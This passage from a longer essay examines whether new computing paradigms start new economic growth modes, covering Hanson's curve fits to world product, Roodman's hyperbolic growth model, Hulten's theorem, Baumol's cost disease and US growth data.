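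Jurvetson's next version, *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), leaves out everything Intel made in the previous 15 years because those chips fall below the frontier. This is reasonable for an envelope curve, but it means the chart moves from whole computers to specialised AI chips. The chart therefore shows what $1,000 buys for the most favourable task at each date, and most computing work can't switch to AI chips so easily.

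The measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the mix of machines. When Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into one index for 2015 to 2022, the doubling time was 16 years if GPUs made up 5% of use by 2022, and 3.6 years if they made up half. Nobody had good data on the actual GPU share.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the test. Nordhaus compared two standard benchmarks for the same 30 personal computers. Over eleven months, one showed improvement at 24% a year and the other at 38%. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a doubling time of 1.7 years when they counted instructions and 2.3 years when they counted arithmetic on decimal numbers.

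Boundaries between paradigms are just as flexible. Jurvetson's 2024 chart uses different colours for GPUs and for chips designed specially for AI, although both are integrated circuits. If GPUs count as a new paradigm, they kept computing improving after progress in CPUs stalled, as Kurzweil's theory predicts, but growth was slower than CPUs had achieved between 1985 and 2005. Jurvetson himself had warned Nagy and colleagues in 2009 that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

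The claim about replacement therefore holds up well, because for eighty years engineers have kept finding ways to make computing rapidly cheaper. The claim about acceleration holds only for the century as a whole, and mostly because of the jump in the 1940s. The price-performance of AI chips now doubles every 1.7 years, slightly slower than the 1.5 years for vacuum-tube computers between 1945 and 1955.

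## How did Hanson find growth modes in the history of the whole economy?

Hanson fitted curves to an estimate of world product that goes back two million years. A formula combining three or four exponentials, each representing a growth mode, matched the estimate closely. However, the ancient data are poor, and a single smoothly accelerating curve can describe much of the same history.

### Two million years of world product

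Most of the series comes from De Long's 1998 paper *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*. De Long multiplied population figures from the economist Michael Kremer by income per head. To estimate early incomes, De Long made the Malthusian assumption that population grew faster when people lived further above subsistence.

De Long also added a fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new kinds of goods that ordinary statistics undervalue, as Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. This adds about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year when spread evenly over the two centuries. It explains part of the gap between Hanson's 15-year doubling time and the slower growth in official figures.

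Hanson kept De Long's series from 10,000 BC onwards and replaced the earlier figures with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. In the May 2000 web version of the paper, he dismisses the older figures as "forty year old speculations from a single source". The finished series has 54 data points, nearly all from the last 12,000 years. The hunting mode is based on the two new estimates and the roughly four million people alive in 10,000 BC. Growth from 10,000 to four million is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years.

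### Adding exponentials together

Hanson first tried modeling world product as the sum of several terms, each with its own starting level and fixed doubling time.

An economy can change growth modes even if each of its parts grows at a fixed rate. Suppose 99% of an economy doubles every 900 years and the other 1% doubles every 15. Total output at first grows by about 0.12% a year. After a century the two parts are about the same size and the total grows by 2.4% a year. After another century it grows by almost 4.7% a year, because the fast part has become most of the economy.

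Hanson chose the levels and doubling times that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10% error counts equally in ancient and modern times. Four terms gave an average error of 1.8%, while three gave a visibly worse fit. The table shows the results in the May 2000 text and those of a second formula that he preferred.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, second formula | Largest term from |
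|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Average error | 1.8% | | 1.7% | |

Hanson found no natural interpretation for the unnamed mode. He thought it appeared only because growth sped up more gradually after 1700 than a sum of two exponentials allows.

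### Sudden and gradual transitions

The second formula removes the unnamed mode by letting each transition have its own speed. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is yᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ). If a is 1, the formula is the plain sum and the weight is the new mode's share of output. If a is very large, the weight jumps from almost zero to almost one as soon as y overtakes x, so the economy switches at once. If a is close to zero, the weight stays near one half even when one mode is far bigger than the other, and the transition takes an extremely long time. (Hanson's text gives x × y for a = 0, which would mean that the growth rates add. In the limit they actually average.)

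For the change from hunting to farming, the best fit was a = 2.4. With the fitted values, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or less than three farming doubling times. Hanson finds such a sharp change plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry, the best fit was a = 0.094, and the same rise takes about 430 years, or 68 industrial doubling times. A plain sum would give 40 years. Hanson suggests that farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

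He therefore calls two modes complements if a is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Economists usually call two goods complements only if a is negative, and perfect substitutes if a = 1. By the usual definition, a = 0.094 barely makes two modes substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 1.1.

The slow transition also explains why industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years in one version and 15 in the other. In the CES fit, the industrial mode does not overtake the old one until 2020. Around 1990 the industrial mode's weight was about 42%, and the old mode added almost nothing to growth. The whole economy therefore grew at about 42% of the industrial mode's rate, and 6.3 years divided by 0.42 is 15 years. So 15 years is the economy's actual doubling time in the late twentieth century, and 6.3 years is the doubling time it would approach as the transition finished.

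This makes the CES version easy to check, because it implies that growth should still be speeding up. By 2025 the doubling time should have been about 12 years, with growth of 5.8% a year. The International Monetary Fund's figure for 2025 is 3.5%, or about 4.2% with De Long's allowance for new goods. The plain sum implies growth of 4.7%, which is closer.

The plain sum also did better in a test that Hanson ran himself. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the next century, while the CES version predicted 22-fold. The actual increase in his series was 37-fold. Hanson preferred the CES version, but its smaller average error is a weak reason to trust the 6.3-year figure.

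### Fast processes inside a slow economy

A sector that makes up 0.1% of output and doubles every two years, while the rest doubles every 15, would be as big as everything else in about 23 years. Hanson expects nearly all such sectors to slow down before then. They need customers, workers and materials, which come mostly from the slower-growing part of the economy.

In rare exceptions, total growth rises to match the fast process. Hanson pictures these as cases where a new sector keeps growing at its own pace even when it dominates the economy, as the exponentials in his formula do. Such a sector could exist for a long time before it noticeably affected total growth, so he looked for early traces of the industrial mode. He found a possible one in scientific journals, whose number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750.

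In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson ranks whatever started farming and industry far above fire, writing, computers and plastics. He argues that a tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one of them makes the tractor only slightly better. The world economy has more interacting parts than any machine, and improvements to them should add up to smooth growth. He notes that world product grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, and that no single technology visibly affected it.

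Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth modes didn't begin earlier is that a mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level before it can work. Alternatively, people in a larger economy may make more attempts and so have more chances to find a new mode.

The curve-fitting supports only part of this view. The close fit shows that a few growth rates are enough to describe the data, but a formula with three or four exponentials will produce three or four modes from almost any accelerating history. The claim that other innovations did not change the growth rate depends more on the argument about averaging.

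### The forecast of a next mode

Hanson projected the next jump in growth by assuming it would resemble earlier ones. In the CES version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He also compared hunting with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these three ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively.

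This apparent precision depends on the formula. The plain sum gave four values, ranging from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years. The forecast also changed between versions. In June 1998, Hanson announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the next mode might have a doubling time between one month and four years. The final paper, from December 2000, gives "roughly two weeks or less", as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Hanson's abstract says the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century.

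The 2008 article gives a new doubling time of a week to a month, based on a speed-up of 60 to 250 times from the current 15 years. But dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months. The published range fits only if the starting doubling time is 6.3 years, as in the CES version.

The timing is less certain still. In the CES version, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come in 2072. Hanson thought the most likely cause of the transition was machines that could replace most human labour.

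The forecast extrapolates from two transitions in human history and a comparison with brains, which Hanson admits are not obviously a form of output. Cold Takes accepts it as a reasonable best guess but notes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

### How good are the ancient data?

The average errors of 1.7% and 1.8% are far smaller than the uncertainty in the data. Roodman cites margins of error for world population of 25% either way in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC.

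De Long's method for estimating incomes also matched later research poorly. He estimated that income per head rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, then only to $512 by 1500. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly, from $467 to $453, between AD 1 and 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500.

The prehistoric population figures are even less reliable. Roodman found that the estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC probably contains an arithmetic error, since the area and population density behind it multiply to 9.65 million. If the larger number were right, the population would have shrunk by more than half by 10,000 BC, and growth in the hunting era would not have been steadily exponential. The genetic estimate for two million years ago has a different problem, because it counts only the breeding population from which people today descend.

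The hunting mode depends heavily on such choices. An earlier draft of Hanson's table, in the mailing-list message *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, had two prehistoric modes, with doubling times of about 1.4 million and 130,000 years. The later version has one, with a doubling time of 224,000 years. The figures for farming and industry hardly changed.

The evidence for the farming mode is also uncertain. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that Kremer's population estimates for the period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The faster growth of the last few centuries is the only part of the record that nobody seriously disputes.

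### One smooth curve instead?

The main alternative to separate modes is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would become infinite. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

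Hanson also tried a simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10%, much larger than that of his own formulas. But it was bound to fit less closely, because it has only two or three adjustable numbers and each of his formulas has eight.

Roodman gave the idea a fairer test by adding random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, to hyperbolic growth. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulated histories. In a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he plots output against the years remaining until the predicted explosion, both on logarithmic scales. The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line on this plot.

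There is a good theoretical case for a smooth curve. A larger economy can support more research and more people who have ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once. Steady growth is harder to explain. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce it only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate.

But Roodman's model predicts poorly where the data are best. When he fitted it only to earlier data, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. Since 1990, output has been unusually low relative to the simulations. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. On a smooth path to that date, output would double within about nine years of 2019, whereas the previous doubling took 19 years. One would expect a new growth mode to produce a sharp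 rise followed by steady growth, and Roodman himself concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the past.

Garfinkel thinks the evidence fits a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits a long hyperbolic trend. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that weak ancient data count against separate modes as well, and that a smooth curve is the simpler starting assumption. He also thinks three exponentials are a very bad fit for the period after 1500, where the data are better. That criticism applies more to a plain sum of three exponentials than to Hanson's CES version, which has a slow transition built in. On balance, the evidence for a distinct industrial mode is fairly good, but the data are too weak to show whether growth before it was steady or already accelerating.

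Roodman also objects to what the sum of exponentials implies about causes. Taken literally, the sum means that every later mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and only needed time to grow. An industrial sector that doubled every 15 years would then have been absurdly small in AD 1, about 10³⁸ times smaller than in 1903, with a yearly output worth far less than a trillionth of a cent.

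This doesn't worsen the fit, since terms that small have no effect on the total. Hanson could say that each exponential begins only when the economy is large enough for it, as his explanation of the transitions suggests. But then the formula would describe how a new mode takes over without explaining why it began.

If growth did accelerate smoothly, there would be no distinct growth modes to contrast with technological paradigms. Hunting, farming and industry would be parts of one curve, with no natural boundaries between them. We could ask how much a new technology had added to the acceleration, but not whether it had started a new mode. Hanson's distinction between the few innovations that change the growth rate and the thousands that don't would also disappear, because in a hyperbolic economy anything that raises output also raises the growth rate a little.

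Price-performance would still be different from world product. Kurzweil's argument would be only slightly stronger, because hyperbolic growth depends on the size of the whole economy, and a new kind of switch affects that size only to the extent that it raises total output.

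## Why can one sector speed up without changing the growth of the whole economy?

A sector's growth counts towards total growth in proportion to the sector's share of the economy's value, so even a large speed-up in a small sector adds little. When a sector's prices fall quickly, its share may also shrink, which can cancel the gain within a few years. Whether it shrinks depends on how readily people use more of the cheaper product in place of other things.

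### Growth as a weighted average

In an economy with two sectors, total growth is the sum of each sector's growth times its value share:

total growth = s × g₁ + (1 − s) × g₂

Here s is the first sector's value share, and g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates of the two sectors' output. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* gives an example in which computers and oranges each get half of all spending, and only computer output is growing, at 10% a year. The whole economy therefore grows at 5%.

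The shares must be current ones. Until 1996, American statisticians valued all output at the prices of a fixed base year, which gave too much weight to goods that had since become cheap. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the United States economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, by 18.8% at 1980 prices and by 37.4% at 1970 prices. The huge fall in computer prices helps explain the gap. People would have bought fewer computers at 1970 prices, so the 37.4% figure is not evidence that a new growth mode had begun.

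A similar rule covers improvements in productivity. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, holds that a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by the size of the gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP:

% change in total output = sales share × % change in the industry's productivity

*How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) gives the example of oil, whose sales are normally about 2% of GDP. If oil producers become 1% less efficient, total output falls by about 0.02%. For a change this small, it makes no difference how long the supply chains are or how easily buyers can find a substitute.

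The theorem uses sales shares, which differ slightly from value shares. Value shares add up to 100%, but sales shares add up to more because firms also sell to one another. For example, the value of a computer's chips is included in both the chip maker's sales and the computer maker's sales. The larger weight is correct because cheaper chips reduce costs at every later stage of production. If every industry sold only to consumers, the two shares would be the same.

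### How the share changes

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in relative prices. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, buyers use σ% more computing relative to everything else.

Suppose productivity in computing grows at g₁ and productivity elsewhere at g₂. If competition passes the savings on to buyers, the relative price of computing falls at the rate g₁ − g₂, and the relative quantity rises at σ times that rate. Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on computing to all other spending changes at this rate:

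growth rate of s/(1 − s) = (σ − 1) × (g₁ − g₂)

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, derive the same rule for any number of consumer industries. If σ is below 1, the goods are complements, and the faster-improving industry loses share because buyers don't increase their purchases enough to make up for the lower price. If σ is 1, the shares stay constant. If σ is above 1, the goods are substitutes, and the faster-improving industry's share of the economy keeps growing.

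The value of σ depends on which products we compare. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, note that whole industries tend to be complements, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. This helps explain how technological paradigms can replace one another completely without taking over the economy. Buyers have little reason to keep using vacuum tubes once transistors do the same job better and more cheaply, but a cheaper computer can't replace a house or a meal.

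### A worked example

Suppose computing makes up 5% of the economy and its productivity grows 20% a year, while productivity in the rest of the economy grows 1%. Total growth is then 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%.

Now a new paradigm doubles computing's rate of improvement to 40%. This is a generous assumption, since most paradigm changes in the history of computing brought no such speed-up. Total growth immediately rises to 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%. What happens next depends on σ, and the table shows the situation ten years later.

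| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing's share | 0.7% | 5% | 72% |
| Total growth with the new paradigm | 1.3% | 2.95% | 29% |
| Total growth without it | 1.4% | 1.95% | 5.9% |
| Extra output thanks to the new paradigm | 2.6% | 10.5% | 166% |

With σ at 0.5, the ratio of spending on computing to other spending falls at 19.5% a year (0.5 × 39%). After ten years, computing's relative price is 1/49 of its starting level and people use about seven times as much computing relative to everything else, so the spending ratio is about a seventh of what it was. Computing is still improving at 40% a year, but it now contributes only about 0.3 percentage points to total growth.

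After a little over seven years, the economy is growing more slowly than it would have without the new paradigm. Faster improvement has shrunk computing's share sooner, so computing's high growth rate adds less to the growth of the whole economy. People are still better off, because total output is 2.6% higher. The new paradigm has raised the level of output without a lasting rise in its growth rate.

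With σ at 2, computing instead grows from 5% of the economy to 72%, and total growth approaches computing's own rate. If this continued, it could become a new growth mode that began with a change of technological paradigm.

The first jump, from 1.95% to 2.95%, is far too small to count as a new growth mode. A sector that stays at 5% of the economy would have to double its productivity every eleven days to speed up total growth 60-fold, as in the smaller of Hanson's two past transitions.

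The example rests on several assumptions:

- Labour is the only input, and its total amount is constant. Workers move freely between sectors, so those who leave computing add to output elsewhere.
- All rates are continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every moment. A continuous rate of 20% adds up to about 22% over a full year.
- Prices follow costs, and σ stays the same throughout.
- Better computers don't change how quickly other sectors improve their own methods.

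The last two assumptions are the most questionable. People keep finding new uses for computers, which can raise computing's share even while its price falls. Between the 1940s and 2005, spending on computing grew much faster than the world economy, which is inconsistent with a constant σ below 1.

There is better evidence for a low σ in recent decades, though much of it is indirect. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) choose 0.3 as their main estimate for the elasticity between tasks. They rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which nearly always find an elasticity below 1. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because part of the measured replacement comes from machines taking over whole tasks. They also note that the share of American income paid to computers has fallen since 2000.

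### Large improvements and diminishing returns

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because a large change also alters the shares. According to Baqaee, oil sales, for example, rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, as embargoes and revolution cut the supply. A loss of the same size would therefore have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, compared with 0.23% when the change in oil's share is ignored.

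For complements, the same mechanism makes each further productivity gain less beneficial, because an industry loses share as it becomes more productive. Further losses do more harm, since the industry gains share as its productivity falls. Baqaee and Farhi compare the retailer Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of about 4% of American GDP. Hulten's theorem gives them equal weight, but a large failure in electricity would be much more damaging, because other businesses can't easily do without it. Improvements in electricity production aren't an equally powerful source of growth, because more electricity adds little once everyone has plenty.

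In simple cases where workers can move freely, Baqaee and Farhi show how quickly the share changes:

change in s = s × (1 − s) × (σ − 1) × % change in productivity

By the same rule as in the worked example, a 10% productivity gain reduces a 5% share to about 4.8% when σ is 0.5. That change is small, but computing has improved by factors of thousands and millions, and gains that large would reduce the share much more at the same σ.

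Hanson's argument about the parts of a tractor relies on the same diminishing returns. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he also notes that personal computers doubled in power per dollar every couple of years, while people using word processors and spreadsheets noticed only small improvements. He concludes that no change to a single small sector could start a new growth mode. He argues that even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital much cheaper.

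These diminishing returns can be strong. Suppose again that computing starts with a 5% share and σ is 0.5. The first tenfold improvement in its productivity raises total output by 7.2%. The second adds 2.3% and the third 0.7%. All later improvements combined, however large, add only another 0.3%. With the share fixed at 5%, Hulten's theorem would give a 12% increase for every tenfold improvement.

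Steady exponential progress in computing could therefore make a shrinking contribution to the economy. For that contribution to stay constant, computing would have to improve ever faster, or people would have to find enough new uses for it to maintain its share.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described how slow sectors take up a growing share of the economy. His *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour grows at a steady rate r, and a stagnant one, where it doesn't grow. In the stagnant sector, the work is often the product itself. A half-hour piece for five horns takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences don't want it played faster. Teaching is similar, since parents object if a school doubles its class sizes.

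Wages in the two sectors have to rise together, or workers would leave the stagnant one. Higher productivity pays for the higher wages in the progressive sector, but nothing offsets them in the stagnant one, so the cost of a concert or a lesson keeps rising relative to that of manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, although it is caused by progress elsewhere rather than any failure in teaching or music.

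If demand for the stagnant sector's output responds strongly to price, that output may dwindle. Baumol thought this had happened to large private houses with many servants. But if people insist on keeping the two outputs in the same proportion, more and more workers must move into the stagnant sector. Total growth with a constant workforce is then:

growth = r / (1 + K × e^(rt))

K is the initial ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the progressive one, and t is time. If the sectors start with equal numbers of workers and r is 4%, the economy first grows at 2% a year. Fifty years later it grows at about 0.5%, even though the progressive sector's productivity is still growing at 4% a year.

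Baumol's formula is the share rule with σ at zero, which means buyers don't substitute between the sectors' products. The progressive sector therefore loses share as fast as its relative productivity rises, and total growth eventually falls towards zero, the stagnant sector's growth rate.

Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the growing share of slowly improving industries in the US economy reduced the total rise in productivity between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. That averages about 0.3 points a year, a noticeable drag when productivity grows by only one or two per cent a year.

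But growth doesn't have to approach zero. Ngai and Pissarides point out that Baumol left capital out of his model, supposedly just to keep it simple. When they include it, the economy can keep growing steadily while workers move into slow industries. Even a school or an orchestra uses buildings and equipment, and the industries that make these goods keep improving.

Their model implies a minimum growth rate for consumption per worker. If capital's exponent in the production function is one-third and productivity in the industry that makes capital goods rises by 2% a year, cheaper capital alone raises consumption per worker by 1% a year, even when consumers spend almost everything on a service whose own productivity is stagnant.

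This is an important exception to the worked example because computers are partly capital goods. Progress in computing could keep adding to growth by making equipment cheaper for everyone. However, Ngai and Pissarides assume that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, which keeps capital's share of income constant. With a lower elasticity, firms would gain less and less from extra equipment unless they also used it to do more of the work.

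### What unlimited software would add

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if software became infinitely productive. They treat the economy as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so tasks that improve slowly are weak links, which limit total output however fast the other tasks improve. The idea goes back to a model by the economist Michael Kremer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the model was partly inspired by the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold.

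With σ at 0.5, the production function has a simple form:

1/Y = a/S + b/R

In the equation 1/Y = a/S + b/R, Y is total output, S is the output of software, R is the output of everything else, and a and b are constants. Software's value share is the fraction of 1/Y that comes from a/S. If S becomes infinite, a/S falls to zero but b/R remains. So if software's share is 2%, unlimited software would reduce 1/Y by 2% and multiply total output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%.

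The gain comes once. If it arrived over ten years, it would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, and then nothing. The formula for other values of σ below 1 is:

gain factor = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs, is 0.3, unlimited software raises output by only 0.9%. The gain is about 6% at σ = 0.75 and grows without limit as σ approaches 1, because the economy could then make up for a shortage of anything else by using more software.

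The calculation slightly understates the gain because it holds the output of everything else fixed. Software workers who were no longer needed could do other jobs. Moving 2% of the economy's resources into the remaining tasks would raise output by roughly another 2%, so the total gain at σ = 0.5 would still be only about 4%, even with an infinite improvement in software.

The result is much less secure for sectors that make up a larger share of GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at one-third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their formula gives a gain of about 19% (they report 18%). With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with σ at 0.75 output more than triples. The conclusion holds for software at any plausible value of σ below 1, but for cognitive work it depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

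These calculations also assume that software keeps doing the tasks it does now. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If software began making such decisions, it would be taking over other tasks, and its present 2% share would no longer be right for the formula.

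### Why spending can't outrun the economy for long

Nothing in the accounts limits price-performance, but spending on one sector can't exceed total spending.

Suppose a sector starts at 1% of the economy and spending on it grows by 20% a year, while the whole economy grows by 3%. If these rates are continuous, its share grows by 17% a year and would reach 100% in ln(100) / 0.17, or about 27 years. A sector starting at 0.1% would take only 13 or 14 years longer.

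The conflict would begin well before the share reached 100%. After about 16 years, the sector would make up 15% of the economy, and its growth alone would account for the full 3% (15% × 20%). From then on, spending on everything else, including food, housing and health care, would have to fall every year, and the sector's customers and suppliers would be getting poorer.

So either the sector slows down, as Hanson expects in nearly every case, or the whole economy speeds up to match it. This limit is especially relevant to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that spending on them has recently grown about 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, a sector that started at 1% of an economy growing by 3% a year would be as large as the whole economy in about nine years.

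Once spending on computing grows only as fast as the economy, the amount of computing can still rise quickly through better price-performance, but it no longer gets extra growth from taking a larger share of people's budgets. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of knowledge could then rise no faster than the economy grows.

### Ways past the weak links

These results all depend on the slow sectors staying slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as a general stock that helps with every task, whereas in practice companies have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. The more people spend on a slow task, the more an inventor can earn by speeding it up.

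This is a serious objection, because progress outside computing has much more weight in total growth. In the worked example, raising the rest of the economy's rate from 1% to 2% would add 0.95 percentage points to total growth. Computing would have to improve by an extra 19 points a year to add as much at first, and with σ below 1 its contribution would then fade. Modest use of computers to improve methods in construction, medicine and transport could therefore do more for growth than a much better chip.

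Still, the incentive to fix bottlenecks isn't new. Schools and hospitals have been expensive for decades, so inventors have long had reason to make them more productive. Coey's argument is stronger if AI makes this kind of research much easier, or if it can do the bottleneck tasks itself. He suggests treating AI as digital labour, which could grow much faster than the human workforce. He also notes that computers may help people do bottleneck tasks better, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that each task uses either people or machines. Coey does not model these changes, so the size of their effect is unknown.

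Hulten's theorem can also understate the value of a new technology. It assumes perfect competition and smooth adjustment, so a customer gains nothing extra when a new supplier arrives. But Baqaee reports that Belgian manufacturers' unit costs fell by about 0.3% for every 1% of suppliers they added. His team estimates that supplier turnover could account for around half of Belgian productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. A new kind of product may therefore contribute more than its initial sales suggest, especially if it has no close substitute.

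Faster progress in one sector therefore need not change the growth of the whole economy. It can do so if the sector keeps or gains a large share of the economy, or if it makes the other sectors improve faster too, but a new computing paradigm doesn't guarantee either.

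## What happened to economic growth while computers went from relays to chips?

The economy did not enter a new growth mode. American output per person kept growing at about 2% a year. The world economy grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, when computers were still rare. Its doubling time then lengthened from about 14 years to 23. Computing affected growth most clearly between about 1995 and 2004, when American productivity growth returned to nearly its postwar pace before slowing again.

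### Growth since 1900

The table lists the main computing technologies alongside the economy's doubling times. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) gives the American growth rates up to 2007, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the growth rates of output per hour since then. The world figures combine standard historical estimates up to 2001 with Roodman's series and the International Monetary Fund's growth rate for 2025.

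| Main computing technology | US output per person | US output per hour | World product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical machines, then relays and vacuum tubes | 34 years (1900–50) | – | 33 years (1870–1913), 38 years (1913–50) |
| Vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits | 28 years (1950–73) | 21 years (1948–73) | 14 years (1950–73) |
| Microprocessors | 38 years (1973–95) | 44 years (1973–95) | 23 years (1973–2001) |
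| Microprocessors and the internet | 33 years (1995–2007) | 25 years (1995–2007) | 19 years (2000–19) |
| Microprocessors, then graphics processors and AI chips | – | 47 years (2007–19), 32 years (2019–26) | 20 years (at the 2025 rate) |

The doubling times don't get shorter down each column, as they would if each change of computing technology had raised the growth rate. World product did grow considerably faster after 1950, but computing can't be the main reason, because only a handful of electronic computers existed then. Much of the extra growth came from countries that were rebuilding after the war and adopting methods American firms already used. Japan's economy grew by 9.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, and Western Europe's by 4.8%.

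The slowdown after 1973 also had causes unrelated to computing. Growth fell to 2.7% a year in Japan and 2.2% in Western Europe, and the economies of the former Soviet Union shrank, while China's growth rose from 5.0% to 6.7%. World growth fell from 4.9% to 3.05%. Slower population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of that drop, so most of it came from slower growth in output per person.

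Hanson saw no mark of any single technology on world growth between 1950 and 2003. He also called that growth relatively steady, although its rate fell by more than a third. In IEEE Spectrum, he commented that the data give little support to the idea that growth has been accelerating recently, and the fall after 1973 strengthens that point. Even in the best period, growth was only 2.3 times as fast as in the decades before the First World War, whereas the smaller of Hanson's two past transitions sped growth up 60-fold.

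World product is still a poor way to detect the effect of one technology, because wars, oil shocks and Chinese reforms could easily hide a contribution of half a percentage point. The United States is a better place to look, because it was already using the most advanced methods and so had little catching up to do.

### Two per cent a year

American output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, after inflation, and its average growth rate hardly changed. An economist in 1929 who extended the trend of the previous fifty years would have missed the 1987 level by only about 5%. That is an error in annual growth of less than 0.1 percentage points, over a period that included the Great Depression, a world war and the first four decades of electronic computing.

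The choice of dates makes little difference. Fernald and Jones (2014) draw a trend of 1.95% a year through the data from 1870 to 2012, and Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, gives 2.0% for 1891 to 2007.

Growth was slightly faster after 1929 (2.23% a year) than before (1.76%). Jones warns against reading this as an acceleration, because growth since 1950 has gone up and down: 2.5% a year until 1973, 1.8% until 1995, 2.55% until 2001 and 1.7% until 2007. The integrated circuit was the basic technology of computing for most of that time.

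In the 2026 essay on AI, Jones lists the inventions behind this record, including electric lighting, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, vacuum tubes, transistors and the internet. Many of them also made research more productive, the feedback Kurzweil's argument relies on. Yet Jones writes, in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, that "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate".

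According to Jones and Tonetti, total factor productivity in American computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, a rate at which it doubles in about five years. In private business as a whole, it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, a rate at which it doubles in about 58 years.

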